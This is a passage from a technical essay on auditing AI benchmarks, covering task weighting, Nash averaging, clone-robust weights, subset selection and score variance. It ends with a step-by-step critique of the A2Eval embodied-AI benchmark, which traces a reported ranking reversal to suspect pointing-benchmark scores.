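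The choice of task weights seems to matter only moderately. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimated time horizons from overall success rates alone. These estimates were usually within 25% of the originals, and METR thinks task weighting probably accounts for most of the difference. The confidence intervals are much wider than that, often a factor of two in each direction. METR calculates them by resampling whole task families, then tasks, then attempts, and recomputing the weights each time.

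### How a published index sets its weights

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes how the firm combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives four categories 25% of the weight each and divides each category's share by hand. The last column below shows the weight of one item relative to that of one AA-Omniscience question.

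| Evaluation | Category | Items | Weight | Relative weight per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | 33 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 1.5 |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 10 |
| FrontierCode | Coding | 132 | 15% | 23 |
| Terminal-Bench | Coding | 66 | 10% | 30 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 15% | 43 |
| CritPt (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 10% | 50 |
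| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 15% | 1 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 2 |

Pooling all the items would give AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, 58% of the total and CritPt, a test of research-level physics, less than 1%.

Fixing each category's total weight limits the effect of duplicate tests. If Artificial Analysis added a copy of Terminal-Bench and kept each of its four categories at 25%, the copy would take weight from the other coding tests but not from the science tests. Fixed totals don't correct for overlap between categories. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both consist of tasks that a model carries out through a command line, and together they account for a quarter of the total weight. Measuring how much of that quarter counts the same skill twice requires models' results on both tests.

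A suite can give four categories equal shares, or it can weight each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in a particular field. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes the second approach for fields such as law and finance. Its indexes reuse most of the same evaluations and set the weights using a list of work activities modelled on O\*NET. AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business apps, has 35% of the weight in the strategy and operations index and 5% in the law index.

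Such weights are easier to defend because they follow from a stated purpose, but they can't change what the items test. The law index uses HLE-Diamond to measure reasoning, including the interpretation of statutes, and the engineering index uses the same benchmark to measure reasoning about design trade-offs. Giving legal reasoning a sensible weight of 15% does little to make the index reflect it if few of the underlying questions resemble legal work.

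### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues propose a way to weight tasks without identifying duplicate tasks first. They treat evaluation as a game between two players. One chooses a mix of models to get the highest score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to keep that score low. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mix. The equilibrium mix of tasks gives the weights, and a model's Nash average is its score under those weights.

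If model X scores +1 on task A and −1 on task B, and model Y scores the reverse, both average zero. Adding an exact copy of A raises X's mean to 1/3 and lowers Y's to −1/3, although the copy provides no new evidence.

In the game, let q be the total weight on A and its copy. X then scores 2q − 1 and Y scores 1 − 2q. The first player picks X if q is above one half and Y if it is below, and gets a positive score either way. The task player can prevent this only by setting q to exactly one half. Any division of that half between A and its copy is an equilibrium, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even. B gets a weight of one half, A and its copy get one quarter each, and the models tie again.

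Nash averaging is provably invariant, meaning that adding a copy of a task or model makes no difference to the result. A plain mean can do badly when tasks overlap, as in an example where task 3b is a minor variant of task 3a.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Mean without 3b | Mean with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
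| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

The variant reverses the whole ranking. At equilibrium, task 1 gets about 70% of the weight and task 3a about 30%, whether or not the suite includes 3b. With these weights, models A and C tie at 85.06 and B scores 85.00.

Nash averaging therefore gives no weight to the variant, as intended, but it also gives none to task 2, which isn't a copy of anything. Models A and C, mixed in the equilibrium proportions, would score higher on task 2 than on tasks 1 and 3a, so putting weight on task 2 would raise the score that the task player is trying to minimize. A task can lose all its weight because it is redundant or because it doesn't help to keep the score down.

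### Near-copies and clone-robust weights

A method is clone-invariant if exact copies can't change its result. Few copies in a real suite are exact, and the guarantee may not hold for near-copies. Suppose X scores 0.98 on the copy of A instead of 1. The task player now always chooses the copy over A, because X does slightly worse on it and Y does no better. The copy's weight rises from a quarter to just over a half, and A's falls to zero.

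The models still tie, and their scores change by only 0.005. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a small change in the results can only slightly increase what either player gains by switching strategies, but they acknowledge that the equilibrium itself can change sharply. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which tasks matter, even when the resulting scores are stable.

Merging only exact copies creates a worse problem, because a trivial edit can sharply change the weights. If a suite contains tasks A and B and an exact copy of A, merging the copies gives B half of the weight. If someone changes one word in the copy, it no longer merges with A, and B's weight drops to a third. Clustering tasks at a similarity threshold of 0.90 causes the same jump when the similarity falls from 0.901 to 0.899.

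Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights that change smoothly instead. They place each item at a point in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, and require that:

- every item gets some weight;
- items in symmetrical positions get equal weights;
- items that are nearly identical get nearly equal weights;
- moving the items slightly changes the weights only slightly;
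- adding a near-copy of an item barely changes the weights of items far from it.

To meet these conditions, they draw a ball of radius r around each item and treat every point inside a ball as a voter. Each voter splits one vote equally among all the items within distance r. An item's weight is its share of all the votes, so the more two items' balls overlap, the more votes they share.

Suppose A, its near-copy and B lie on a line, with B far from the other two, and let the radius be 1.

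| Distance from A to its near-copy | Weight of A | Weight of near-copy | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 33% | 33% | 33% |

There is no cut-off at which the weights jump, but someone still has to choose the radius, and the choice affects the weights. At a distance of 1, B gets 33% of the weight with a radius of 0.5, 40% with a radius of 1, and 48% with a radius of 5.

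The distance measure matters even more, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of measure to the user. In the projectile example, a distance based on wording would make items 1 and 2 share weight, although one needs a school formula and the other escape velocity. A distance based on models' results would probably separate them, but those distances would change whenever someone added models.

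The radius is also harder to choose when embeddings have many dimensions. Two balls whose centres are a fifth of a radius apart overlap by 90% on a line, but by only about 5% in 384 dimensions, a common embedding size. For near-copies to share much weight, the radius therefore has to be much larger than the distance between them. A value that seems reasonable in two dimensions could leave the copies counting almost in full.

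Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that a weighting cannot always both treat near-identical items alike and give a group of near-copies the total weight of one original. Suppose three near-copies share half of the total weight. If they are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a sixth. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one item and get an eighth each, while the third gets a quarter. This holds however close together all three are, so practically identical items could have weights that differ by a factor of two. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the requirement on the group's total weight. Inverse-cluster weights meet it, but they jump at the edge of each cluster.

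For most audits, inverse-cluster weights computed at a few different thresholds are probably good enough. If the ranking is the same at each threshold, smoother weights are unlikely to change it.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend exact invariance to more complicated comparisons, such as those in Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and vote between two models' answers. They point out that someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts on which it does well. They describe the arena as a game with three players, two choosing models and one choosing prompts. Earlier clone-invariant methods work only for two players with directly opposed interests, but deviation ratings allow any number of players and any payoffs. The method uses a broader kind of equilibrium, in which the players can coordinate, and rates each option by how much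 a player would lose on average by switching to it. The guarantee again covers exact copies.

### Copies can express importance

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object to making evaluations invariant to copies of tasks. If adding copies never changes the result, a designer can't give an important task more weight by repeating it, and Nash averaging offers no other way to do so. Balduzzi and colleagues, who proposed Nash averaging, concede that it "removes control from the user", who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

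The equilibrium weights can also be hard to defend. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. It put all the weight on four games and left the top four agents tied. When they added a human player and an agent that moves at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout remained from the original four.

One weighting of AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. GPT-4 ranked first on every task except web shopping, but it tied with GPT-3.5-turbo under this weighting.

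Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter that ranks the models, and combine the rankings with established voting rules. Some of these rules are unaffected by copies of a model, and the user decides how many votes each task gets. But a copied task still gets a second vote, so the auditor has to find duplicate tasks first. Rankings also omit the size of each lead, which Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge may be useful.

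The objection is a strong reason not to let the equilibrium choose the weights, but it doesn't justify leaving copies in a suite. A designer who thinks a skill deserves 70% of the score can say so in the target distribution, where others can see and dispute it. If the designer repeats items instead, readers can't tell whether the copies were deliberate. The formula at the start of this section uses cluster size to cancel the effect of copying, and separately uses the target share to set each skill's importance.

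### Repair the suite before shrinking it

Methods for shrinking a benchmark usually aim to reproduce the full set's ranking of models. A subset can do this well and still leave out whole subjects. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) examined published subsets of MMLU, which has 57 subjects. The 100 items from tinyBenchmarks covered 46 of them, and a subset of about the same size from metabench covered 37. Both subsets ranked 17 models much as the full MMLU does, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

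Most of these gaps arise because the subsets are small. MMLU's subjects range from 100 test questions to more than 1,500, so by my calculation a random 100 items would cover about 41 subjects on average. tinyBenchmarks covers slightly more subjects than expected by chance, and metabench slightly fewer. Two items from each subject would cover all 57 with 114 items, but two items are far too few to measure performance in any subject.

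EffiEval selects items by recording which neurons contribute most to a model's answer to each question, then repeatedly adding the question that brings in the most new neurons. On MMLU, it took 2,082 items, 15% of the total, to reach 80% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates. This subset covered all 57 subjects and had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the full benchmark.

A random sample of 2,082 items had a correlation of 0.994, and it would almost certainly cover every subject too, since even a subject with 100 questions would contribute about 15. When Wang and colleagues selected the same number of items with Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell to 0.969, lower than with random selection.

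Agreement with the full benchmark is the wrong goal if that benchmark is faulty. In the invented suite, X leads by 70% to 69% only because of four repeated questions and the large share of items on skill A. A subset that reproduces this order keeps the bias. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues similarly write that preserving the original ranking may not be the best objective when a dataset tests the same capabilities repeatedly. The same concern applies to EssenceBench and any other method that judges a subset by the original scores.

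An auditor should therefore calculate the corrected ranking first, then look for a smaller set of items that reproduces it. A simple way to start is to sample items at random within each skill, taking at most one from each cluster.

### Fill gaps with new items

A skill with only a few items can have any weight the auditor likes, but a large one makes the whole score imprecise. If skill i has weight Wᵢ and nᵢ independent items, each with variance σᵢ², then

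Var(score) = Σ Wᵢ² σᵢ² / nᵢ.

A skill's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight, so tripling the weight multiplies the contribution by nine. If the items form clusters, nᵢ should be the effective number of items.

The table shows the formula's results for the invented suite, under the simplifying assumptions that all items are independent and that a model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly.

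| Items on A, B and C | Weights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 70/20/10 | 5.0 points |
| 70, 20, 10 | Equal | 6.8 points |
| 130, 20, 10 | Equal | 6.6 points |
| 70, 20, 70 | Equal | 4.7 points |

With equal weights, the ten items on skill C produce 61% of the variance. Adding 60 items for A barely improves precision, while adding 60 for C makes the score more precise than the original. For a fixed total number of items, the score is most precise when the number of items on each skill is proportional to Wᵢσᵢ.

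The Intelligence Index has the same problem on a larger scale. If each of its 5,156 items were an independent pass-or-fail question with a 50% pass rate, its weights would make the overall score only as precise as one from about 840 equally weighted items. The 110 science items have 25% of the weight and would produce 48% of the score's variance. These estimates are rough because several of the evaluations don't use simple pass rates, but they indicate that new items would help most in science.

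METR's suite has had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the earlier version of the suite, although the best models' time horizons passed through that range in 2025. METR then enlarged the suite, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the new version as nearly saturated and calls for longer tasks. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Giving more weight to the few longest tasks would not solve this, because the estimate would then depend even more on which long tasks happen to be in the suite.

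Adding items to a suite means that old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models evaluated on the earlier suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring but not a strict test, because those intervals are wide. A developer who adds items should rerun as many old models as possible and publish both sets of scores.

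The new items also need to come from different sources, since variants of one question would add little evidence.

### When to keep repetition

Some repetition is worth keeping, because variants of an item that aren't exact copies make the score more precise. Running the same item several times helps less. Artificial Analysis runs each CritPt problem five times, which gives a better estimate of how a model does on those 40 problems but doesn't make them more representative of physics.

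Variants of the same question also show whether a model is consistent. Suppose one model solves the same 80% of questions however they are worded, and another has an independent 80% chance of solving each variant of every question. Both average 80%. But if each question has five variants, the first model gets all five right on 80% of questions and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵). A suite with one variant per question can't distinguish them. An auditor can count each cluster of variants as one question in the main score and separately report the share of clusters in which a model solves every variant.

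Near-copies can also reveal memorisation. If a model does much better on a published question than on new variants of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the published one in training.

The comparison is much less clear without matched copies. METR recalculated its time horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. METR traced nearly all of this drop to RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. All five are public, so removing the public tasks also removed every task of that kind. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. A private near-copy of each RE-Bench task would have let METR compare public and private versions without changing the mix of skills.

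## A published audit checked step by step: ten benchmarks for embodied AI

*A2Eval*, which Zhang and colleagues posted in February 2026, carries out most steps of an audit for embodied AI, models that interpret images and video so that a robot can act on them. The paper pools ten benchmarks, eight of which were also in the physical-AI audit, and uses AI agents to label the items and select a smaller suite that covers capabilities more evenly. It reports that the new suite's ranking of 13 models agrees slightly better with human rankings. The paper gives enough figures to check its main example, and those figures suggest a different cause from the one it names.

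### How the agents chose capabilities and items

Two Gemini 3 Pro agents write the list of capabilities. One reads descriptions of the ten benchmarks and proposes a list. The other criticises any capability that is too general, overlaps with another or has too few items. Once the list stops changing, five GPT-4o voters each assign every item to the one most relevant capability, and the majority vote determines the assignment. The resulting counts go back to the critic, and the process repeats until the list is stable.

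Merging capabilities that have few items is risky in a coverage audit, because those are the capabilities the auditor is looking for. Zhang and colleagues cite the fact that only 19 of 24,519 items fit none of the eight final capabilities as evidence of good coverage. But the list was built to fit those items, so it would be expected to fit them even if all ten benchmarks left out an important skill.

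The agents may also have contributed less to the list than the paper suggests. Some of the same researchers had already labelled 27,667 items from ten embodied datasets for *Pelican-VL 1.0* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model for robots. Seven of the eight capabilities in *A2Eval* have the same names as capabilities in that report. The eighth, reasoning about changing scenes, resembles a combination of the report's remaining two.

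To select items, the method turns each item's text and images into an embedding, sorts each capability's items into 500 clusters, and keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster. If a capability has fewer than 500 items, the method keeps them all.

| Capability | Items in the pool | Items kept | Share in *Pelican-VL 1.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 10,565 (43.1%) | 500 (13.2%) | 30.6% |
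| Perceiving and locating objects | 6,218 (25.4%) | 500 (13.2%) | 3.8% |
| Quantities and numbers | 3,185 (13.0%) | 500 (13.2%) | 22.2% |
| Scenes and actions | 1,864 (7.6%) | 500 (13.2%) | 19.4% |
| Decisions and planning | 1,104 (4.5%) | 500 (13.2%) | 3.3% |
| Affordances (what one can do with an object) | 773 (3.2%) | 500 (13.2%) | 2.3% |
| Changing scenes | 425 (1.7%) | 425 (11.2%) | 14.9% |
| Physical and causal reasoning | 366 (1.5%) | 366 (9.7%) | 3.5% |

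The kept items add up to 3,791, although the paper gives the total as 3,781. By my calculation, using the entropy measure, the shares in the pool are equivalent to 4.7 equal categories, and those in the new suite are equivalent to 8.0. The overall score is a plain average of the eight capability scores, so physical reasoning has 12.5% of the weight despite having 9.7% of the items.

### How far to trust the labels

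The last column of the table is a useful check. *Pelican-VL 1.0* may not have used the same ten datasets, which could explain some of the differences, but the fall in perception's share from 25.4% to 3.8% is very large. In both studies, however, physical reasoning, affordances and planning each account for less than 5% of the items. I trust that finding more than any of the exact shares.

Some of the boundaries are hard to draw. *Pelican-VL 1.0* gives "Can the tissue box fit behind the chair?" as an example of physical reasoning and "Can the speaker fit left of the cup?" as an example of spatial reasoning. If the voters in *A2Eval* mislabeled 1% of the spatial items as physical reasoning, those items would make up 29% of the physical reasoning set. Majority voting removes occasional errors, but the five voters are copies of one model, so they are likely to share systematic errors.

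Zhang and colleagues tested the labels with five experts and 100 items per capability. The experts' labels had an average kappa of 0.78 with the automatic ones, and agreement among the experts was 0.80. However, the experts corrected labels proposed by GPT-4o, which had also produced the automatic labels, instead of labeling the items from scratch. Both agreement figures rise when an expert accepts a plausible suggestion.

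Each set of 100 was also balanced between likely positive and likely negative examples. This makes sense for measuring agreement on a rare capability, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate in the full pool. About 50 negative examples are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from zero, and a 1% rate is enough to distort the physical reasoning set.

### What "92% similarity" measures

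Zhang and colleagues write that current benchmarks show "up to 92% sample similarity". The figure comes from a heatmap in which each cell compares two whole benchmarks, so it isn't the percentage of items that are duplicates. The appendix gives the highest value as 91%, for RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place. In both, a model must point to a place in an image, and the sample prompts end with instructions for formatting the answer. Shared wording like this could produce a high similarity even if no two items had the same image or answer.

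The paper's examples of redundant items are also less alike than the near-duplicates in an ordinary audit. In one pair, the first question is how many towels are in a room, and the second is how many "unique towels and/or mats" are in a room. The questions are of the same type, but they come from different benchmarks, and nothing indicates that they are about the same room.

The evidence that the two pointing benchmarks overlap is better, because they ranked models similarly in the physical-AI audit even after an adjustment for general ability.

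The 85% reduction reported in the abstract of *A2Eval* results from its cap of 500 items per capability. A cap of 250 would have removed 92% of the same pool. The paper elsewhere describes the reduction as filtering out "85% redundant samples", but the selection doesn't use the heatmap or any similarity threshold.

The cap also leaves the two smallest capabilities untouched, so any copies among their items remain. Those copies now matter more, since a physical reasoning item has about eight times the weight it would have in a plain average of the whole pool.

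### Cost savings and automatic scoring

The new suite cut the total running time for seven models from 598.6 to 135.7 hours on eight GPUs, a saving of 77%. One model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, accounted for 69% of the original time. It finished the new suite 4.6 times as fast as the original, and the other models finished 3.4 to 4.2 times as fast.

Any sample of this size would save a lot of time. The number of items fell by a factor of 6.5, more than the running time did, so the selected items must be slower than average. For Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, each one took about 40% longer than average. The comparison also leaves out the labelling, which required about 123,000 GPT-4o judgments for each complete round of votes. This extra work is small per model only if many models are tested on the suite.

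Another agent writes the code that runs the models and scores their answers. For the three models tested, the final scores from this code differed from those of reference code by 2.6% to 3.8%. The difference was about 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 48.2. That model's perception score differed by 8%, or about 4 points.

Such errors matter because the scores are close. Among the top eight models, six of the seven gaps between adjacent scores are less than half a point. Even with perfect scoring code and independent items, each overall score would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. An error that affected every model equally would not change the ranking, but the reported differences vary between models and don't show whether each score rose or fell.

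### The comparison with human ratings

The new suite's ranking of the 13 models has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the original suite.

This is a very small improvement. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and by my count the new suite puts 67 of them in the same order as the human raters do, compared with 64 for the original. The two suites order seven pairs differently, and the new suite matches the raters on five of these and the original on two. Three of those five pairs come from just three models, with human scores of 62.5, 61.5 and 61.3, so small changes in the ratings could have reversed their order. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.95.

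Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method help. A sample with the original proportions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings. Balancing the capabilities but selecting items at random within them gave 0.82, and adding the clusters gave 0.85. They conclude that both parts are essential. But the first sample was meant to imitate the original suite, and its correlation was 0.02 lower than the suite's. Differences of a few hundredths could therefore easily come from which items a method happened to select, and only repeated samples would rule this out.

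For the human ratings, each model received eight short videos of places such as a home, a warehouse and a hospital, and wrote a step-by-step plan for a task in each. In the home, the task was to put away shoes, throw out rubbish and load a washing machine. At least three people rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model wrote it.

Hiding the models' names and using new tasks are strengths. The weakness is that seven of the eight capabilities have a close counterpart among the criteria, and all eight criteria count equally. A suite that gives equal weight to nearly the same list has an advantage in matching the resulting score, so the comparison can't show that equal weights are right. A single overall rating of each plan would have been a more independent test, and the share of tasks a robot completes by following the plan would have been better still.

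The largest disagreement with the human raters is over InternVL-3.5-30B, which both suites rank seventh and the raters rank twelfth. This model accounts for nearly half of the sum of squared rank differences between the new suite and the human ranking.

### Rebalancing doesn't explain the reversal

The paper's main example is a pair of models whose ranking reverses between the two suites. On the original suite, Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads the newer but smaller Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct 51.1 to 48.4. On the new suite it trails 54.8 to 61.5, and human raters also rated it lower, 61.3 to 62.5.

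Zhang and colleagues' scores for each capability contradict their explanation of the reversal. They attribute it to rebalancing. They say that spatial reasoning dominated the original suite, and that Qwen3 is much better at physical reasoning and planning, which made up little of it.

| Capability | Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 67.5 | 49.1 | +18.4 |
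| Perceiving and locating objects | 55.0 | 57.5 | −2.5 |
| Quantities and numbers | 58.3 | 51.9 | +6.3 |
| Scenes and actions | 53.2 | 56.0 | −2.8 |
| Decisions and planning | 66.3 | 55.2 | +11.1 |
| Affordances | 60.1 | 67.2 | −7.1 |
| Changing scenes | 64.3 | 55.6 | +8.7 |
| Physical and causal reasoning | 67.1 | 45.6 | +21.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 61.5 | 54.8 | +6.7 |
| Average with the original shares | 61.7 | 53.0 | +8.7 |

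The last row is my own calculation. Qwen3 leads with either set of weights, but rebalancing reduces its lead. Giving more weight to physical reasoning and planning adds 3.3 points to the lead, while giving less to spatial reasoning removes 5.6. By the condition for a rank reversal, a tie would require moving 55% of the original weight to affordances, the capability where Qwen2.5 does best relative to Qwen3.

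A Qwen3-VL-30B model also scores higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on *SpatialScore* (2025), a separate test of spatial reasoning, by 48.6 to 45.4. A suite dominated by spatial questions should therefore have favoured Qwen3 from the start.

The capability scores come only from the selected items, so the selection within each capability could explain part of the change. But its effect would have to be large, because with the original shares Qwen3 scores 13 points higher than it did on the original suite, while Qwen2.5 scores only two points higher.

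### Two pointing benchmarks probably do

*Pelican-VL 1.0* reports scores on the same ten benchmarks for 12 of the 13 models, and these scores suggest a simpler explanation. For all 12, the plain average of the ten scores is within about two points of the original score in *A2Eval*. The original suite therefore seems to give each benchmark a tenth of the weight, however many items it has. If so, the 43.1% share of spatial items was not the weight of spatial reasoning in the original ranking.

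In that report, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct scores 1.7 on Where2Place and 0.6 on RefSpatial-Bench, compared with 38.1 and 24.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen2.5 has the higher average across all ten benchmarks, 51.3 to 47.1, but excluding these two puts Qwen3 ahead, 58.5 to 56.2.

Scores this close to zero suggest a fault in the prompt or the scoring. *Pelican-VL 1.0* marks both scores as unusually low or different from official results, and suggests that the models are sensitive to prompt wording. The developer's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model 53.1 on RefSpatial-Bench. *LightNav-0* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, reports 64.0 on Where2Place and 45.5 on RefSpatial-Bench for Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model. A format mismatch could cause such a failure, because if a model gives positions from 0 to 1,000 and the scoring code is written for 0 to 1, nearly every answer counts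 as wrong.

Replacing only Qwen3's RefSpatial-Bench score with the developer's figure puts Qwen3 ahead by 52.3 to 51.3, without any rebalancing. The original order therefore depends on one suspicious score. This isn't a fair comparison, though, because the developer may have used a prompt that suits its model, and a better prompt might help Qwen2.5 too.

Redundancy made the problem worse because a single weakness in pointing counted twice. Combining the two pointing benchmarks into one column would reduce Qwen2.5's lead from 4.2 points to 1.3.

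The new suite may avoid the problem because it contains few of these items. Where2Place has 100 items and RefSpatial-Bench about 200, out of a pool of 24,519. Alternatively, the new scoring code may read the answers correctly. Results for each source benchmark within the new suite would show which explanation is right.

The suspicious score also affects the comparison with human ratings. Replacing it with the developer's figure moves Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct from tenth to seventh on the original suite, matching its rank in the human ratings. The original suite's correlation with the human ratings then rises from 0.83 to 0.87, higher than the new suite's 0.85. Replacing all three RefSpatial-Bench scores that *Pelican-VL 1.0* marks as doubtful raises the original suite's correlation to 0.89.

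I wouldn't conclude from this that the original suite is better, because these replacements correct only Qwen models and the new suite has an odd score of its own. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct gets 55.0 on spatial reasoning, 12.5 points less than a much smaller model in the same family and 16.3 less than its own version that reasons before answering. Giving it that version's spatial score would move it from sixth to fourth and raise the new suite's correlation to 0.86. With so few models, one doubtful score can affect the results more than the entire repair does.

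In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their code and data would be public soon. No release, revised version or published reply appears to have followed. The two models' raw answers to the pointing questions would be enough to check whether a formatting fault caused the reversal.
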